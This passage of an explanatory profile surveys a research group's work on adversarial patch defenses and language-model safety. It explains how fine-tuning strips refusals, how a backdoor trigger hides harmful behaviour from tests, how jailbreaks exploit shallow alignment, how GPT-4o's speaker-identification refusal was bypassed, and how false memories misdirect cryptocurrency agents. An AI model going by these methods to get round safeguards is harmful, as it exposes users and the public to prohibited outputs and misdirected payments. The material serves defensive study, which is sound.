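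- "Cat" can't pass the second round as a minority label, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and produce "dog".
- "Cat" can't win as the majority label. "Dog" would then be a minority label, and the mask that hides the patch would give "dog" under every second mask, so the defense would already have accepted it.

Checking the condition requires the correct label, so researchers can certify test images but not a new image from a car's camera. The share of test images that pass is a lower limit on the defense's accuracy under attack.

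In 2021, PatchCleanser correctly classified 83.9 percent of unaltered images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, compared with 84.8 percent for the same classifier without it. For 62.1 percent of images, it guaranteed a correct classification despite any square patch covering 2 percent of the image. The best earlier defense guaranteed this for 26 percent and correctly classified 54.6 percent of unaltered images. Most earlier methods limited the damage from a patch by using classifiers that processed small parts of an image separately, which reduced accuracy, whereas PatchCleanser works with any classifier.

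With 36 masks, the defense took about 0.67 seconds per image, while some earlier defenses took less than 0.05 seconds. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but had a certified accuracy of 44.3 percent. The defender also has to estimate the largest likely patch, and the guarantee fails if the real patch is bigger. Bigger patches require bigger masks, which hide more of the object. For a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image, certified accuracy was 20.5 percent.

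Later work tried to reduce these drawbacks. *PatchCURE* (2023) adapted the method so that the masks could cover the features a network had extracted from an image, as well as the image itself. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) kept PatchCleanser's procedure but changed how the classifier was trained.

PatchCleanser gives each image one label, but a street scene may contain a dog, a bicycle and several people. Dennis Jacob of the University of California, Berkeley, led an extension to such images. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats the presence of each kind of object as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each one. The same masked images can be reused for every question, so the extra computing time is small.

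Jacob and colleagues also found a way to prove more when there is only one patch. A patch in the lower left might hide the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three is guaranteed to be found, but one patch can't be in both places, so the classifier is certain to find at least one of them.

They measured performance by average precision, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the objects in an image and reports fewer that aren't there. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, the classifier scored 85.3 percent on unaltered images with the defense and 91.1 percent without it. Its guaranteed score against a patch covering 2 percent of the image was 44.9 percent, about three points of which came from the reasoning about location. The team thought the guarantee was so much lower partly because a mask can easily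 cover a small object completely.

Mittal's funding for PatchDEMUX included grants from OpenAI and FAR AI for research on keeping highly capable AI safe. By then his group was also studying adversarial inputs to language models.

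## Language model safety and AI agents

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. Its developer then trains it further on answers people have written and ratings of the model's own answers, so that it follows instructions but declines harmful requests. This second stage includes safety alignment. A jailbreak is a way of getting an aligned model to answer a request it should decline. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, for instance to turn a general chatbot into a school tutor. Anyone can fine-tune a published model, such as Meta's Llama 2. Other companies, including OpenAI, have let customers upload examples and done the training for them.

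### Fine-tuning can remove refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether safety alignment survives fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie of Princeton led the work with Yi Zeng of Virginia Tech. The paper lists Mittal and Peter Henderson, then at Stanford, as equal advisers. Ruoxi Jia of Virginia Tech and Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research were co-authors. The paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), according to Paper Digest (2026).

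The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. It then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

Some of the training data was openly harmful. Another set contained no openly harmful content but trained the model to put obedience first. The rest was harmless and included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

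| Training data | Llama 2, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples stressing obedience (longest run) | 0% → 68.2% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because the team used different standing instructions with each dataset. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, even ten openly harmful examples raised the rate to 88.8 percent, at a cost of less than 20 cents.

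The harmless data did less damage, but an ordinary customer would have no reason to expect any. A company making a tutor for high school students, for example, might assume that the original refusals still worked. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may work against training it to decline. After harmless fine-tuning, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest.

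The team tried several protections, and each helped only in part:

- **Screening the training data.** OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 openly harmful requests. GPT-4 caught all 100 examples, but neither it nor any other tool flagged the obedience data.
- **Adding safety examples.** Mixing 100 examples of refusals with the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8 to 23.0 percent. With Alpaca, adding 1,000 such examples cut it only from 31.8 to 22.1 percent.
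- **Testing the finished model.** An attacker can train a model to misbehave only when a request contains a hidden trigger. One such model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2 percent in the ordinary test and 63.3 percent with the trigger.

These results date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. The team told OpenAI about the results before publication and expected that the company might change its protections. The grades measured whether an answer broke the rules and did not estimate how much real harm it could do.

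*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a later study by several of the same researchers, found that the effect of harmless fine-tuning on refusals varied by model and dataset. Llama 2's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent after training on conversation summaries and to 15.4 percent after training on database queries, but only to 3.3 percent after training on math problems. Google's Gemma started at 1.8 percent and never exceeded 2.9 percent on the same three datasets. Openly harmful data raised both models' rates above 80 percent.

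### Safety training that stops after a few words

In the 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues also proposed that refusals are so easy to lose because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. Henderson had moved to Princeton by then, and three of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper was one of three that ICLR 2025 named as outstanding.

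A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. The probability of a particular harmful answer is therefore

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

Training can bring this close to zero by making the first token very unlikely, without lowering the second factor. The model will then look safe in ordinary tests, but if it ever produces that first token, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training.

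The team found signs of this in Llama 2 and Gemma. Nearly all of both models' refusals used the same few stock phrases. The team then took the original versions of the models, which had no safety training, and started each answer with a refusal phrase. Llama 2's harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

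To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, the team compared the aligned and original models' predictions at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match:

D = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

Here P is the aligned model's prediction, Q is the original model's, and the sum covers every possible next token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

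Qi and colleagues blamed the way developers train models. People who write example answers for training don't start a harmful answer and then stop partway, so the training data has no examples of this. When training instead relies on ratings of the model's own answers, the model soon opens with a refusal every time, and raters have almost no harmful continuations to penalize.

This would explain several weaknesses that researchers had treated separately. Some jailbreaks supply the beginning of the answer, others add text to the request that makes a compliant opening more likely, and others sample many answers until one starts differently. Each only has to get past the opening. Fine-tuning on harmful data also changed the first few tokens most, and six training steps raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. "The safety mechanisms that should prevent harm are very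 fragile," Mittal said in an article by O'Regan (2025), *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

### Two repairs

The first repair trains a model to recover from a harmful start. For 256 harmful requests, the team built answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal after up to 100 tokens. Such text is incoherent, so it rarely occurs in ordinary training data. To keep the model useful, the researchers also included harmless instructions paired with Llama 2's own earlier answers. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on the 330 requests.

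| Type of jailbreak | Original Llama 2 | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. In a standard comparison, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. It also kept more of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safeguards. Meta hadn't published its full training process, so the team added the recovery examples to a finished model and couldn't test them in safety training from the start.

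The second repair protects the opening during fine-tuning. Normally, every token in a training example pulls on the model with full weight. The new method multiplies each token's pull by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

where r is how many times more likely the token has become than it was in the original aligned model. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As r grows, the pull weakens, and a larger β makes it weaken sooner. The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times more likely, its pull falls to about 2 percent of normal if it is the third token in the answer, but only to 89 percent if it is the thirtieth.

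With this limit, the openly harmful data raised Llama 2's rate to 4.6 percent instead of 88.9 percent, and Gemma's to 1.9 percent instead of 81.6 percent. The models learned harmless tasks about as well as they did with ordinary fine-tuning. The one clear exception was math, where Llama 2 solved 37.4 percent of the problems instead of 41.7 percent. The repair suits companies that run the fine-tuning themselves, since someone who has downloaded a model can train it without the limit.

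Qi and colleagues described both repairs as first steps, and warned that attackers might adapt to them.

### What later research found

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) built on the idea by testing a method that presents safety examples in planned stages. It measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe answers, up to the 128th token. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large as with a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also resisted supplied openings better, as the theory predicts.

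*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gave a mathematical account of the problem. Its main theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens, so the model's later predictions remain close to those of the original model. More training of the same kind wouldn't fix this. *ShallowDefend* (2026) had the model assess a request before committing to an answer or a refusal. The effect of safety training then peaked around that decision rather than at the first few tokens.

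Other work suggests limits to the theory of shallow alignment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm grow clearer further into a harmful answer, and that researchers can read them by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So the model may contain information about harm that its output doesn't show. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concluded that the evidence for shallow alignment holds for selected models and settings, and doesn't show that safety as a whole is only a filter added on top of the model.

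Refusals can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to token position. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that refusals in four models depended heavily on a single internal feature. They trained models to develop several independent refusal features, which cut the average success rate of six jailbreaks to 1.6 percent. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, addressed a similar weakness. Refusals relied on a small set of neurons, so they switched those neurons off during training to make the model use others for refusal.

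### Safety and security

Mittal has also co-written position papers on managing AI risks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 25 authors, with Mittal listed last. They include Henderson, Jia, Xie, Arvind Narayanan and Mittal's former postdoctoral adviser, Dawn Song.

In their terms, safety means preventing a system from harming the world, and security means protecting it from people who want to exploit it. Safety research has mostly dealt with accidents, so it tries to make harm rare on average, while security research assumes an attacker who looks for the worst case. A fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses may occur every time if an attacker can trigger it.

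The distinction affects how people judge jailbreaks. Critics have pointed out that a jailbroken chatbot's bomb-making instructions are often naive and impractical, so the jailbreak does little harm. Qi and colleagues replied that, from a security perspective, a broken safeguard is a failure even if it does little harm. Developers will need safeguards that still work when models become more capable, and they can study how to build them before the answers become dangerous.

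The paper also warns against judging every safeguard by the security standard. A filter that a determined attacker can defeat may still prevent many accidents, but a company that cares only about attackers might discard it. The 2023 fine-tuning results illustrate both attacks and accidents, since attackers chose the harmful data, while the harmless data caused unintended damage.

Definitions matter for policy because a rule about "safety" may leave security out. A US National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. In 2014, the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices, although it already had safety rules for them. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both ideas, which can confuse international negotiations. Researchers still disagree about whether one field contains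 the other. The authors didn't try to settle this and asked only that risk management cover both. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise treated the two as distinct and called for a single framework to manage them.

### What an audio model needs to hear

In a second position paper, *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied the principle of least privilege to voice assistants. This principle, which dates back to at least 1975 in computing, holds that each part of a system should have only the access it needs for its job. The researchers argued that many language models have more access to people's voices than they need. Luxi He and Qi led the Princeton team, which included Mittal and Henderson.

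Early voice assistants turned speech into text and passed only the text to the language model. Many newer models receive the sound itself, which can reveal a speaker's identity, sex and mood. The team tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify 12 public figures from recordings newer than its training data. They removed clips in which the words alone revealed the speaker. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to identify speakers, but the team easily got around this. GPT-4o's accuracy then ranged from 11.5 percent for the poet Ocean Vuong to 100 percent for Donald Trump.

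In another test, 43 synthetic voices spoke the same sentence about being a great construction worker, so a model given only the text would have received identical input each time. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65 percent of the male voices and 34.8 percent of the female ones. Some variations of the test showed less bias or none, so this gap isn't a general measure of the model's bias.

He and his colleagues recommended that developers use transcription wherever it is enough, as it may be for an assistant that carries out spoken commands. A language tutor needs audio to assess pronunciation, but developers could try to remove the features that identify the speaker. Doing this without losing useful sound is an open research problem. The team also called for public tests of what models infer from voices, because many existing benchmarks reward models for guessing age, sex or emotion.

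Two objections are that better refusal training would be simpler and that models that analyze images pose similar risks. The authors accepted that robust training could help but noted that they had easily bypassed GPT-4o's refusal training. They also argued that sound is easier to filter than images because a transcript removes the voice.

### Protecting an agent's memory

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that let it take actions, such as making a payment. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Atharv Patlan, Peiyao Sheng and colleagues found that false entries in an agent's stored memory can misdirect its later actions. According to d'Oleire Uquillas's *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Mittal and Pramod Viswanath, both at Princeton, supervised Patlan, Sheng and Ashwin Hebbar on the project. Sheng worked at the Sentient Foundation, where Viswanath also had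 a post.

The study concerned agents that handle cryptocurrency, where nobody can reverse a mistaken payment. Of three programs that scan for malicious instructions, the best still missed about half of the false memories. Patlan and colleagues suspect this is because the programs scan for new commands, while a false memory resembles a record of something already settled.

The team fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on ordinary tasks and on tasks with false memories. This worked much better than adding warnings to the model's standing instructions.

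| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done correctly under attack | Tasks done correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| Warnings | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

The warnings stopped some attacks but made the agent less able to do what its user asked. The comparison covered 31 single-step tasks and 121 attacks, so it doesn't show how well fine-tuning would protect an agent during longer tasks.

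The team also discussed protections outside the model. An agent could be restricted to sending money to addresses on an approved list, or required to ask the user to confirm risky actions through a separate channel, such as email. A list is awkward for people who often pay new recipients, and an attacker might find a way to change it. Frequent confirmations defeat the purpose of automation, so the team regarded them as a last resort. For the longer term, they recommended training models to understand financial duties as an auditor would, and using memory systems that isolate records and check their integrity before an agent acts on them.
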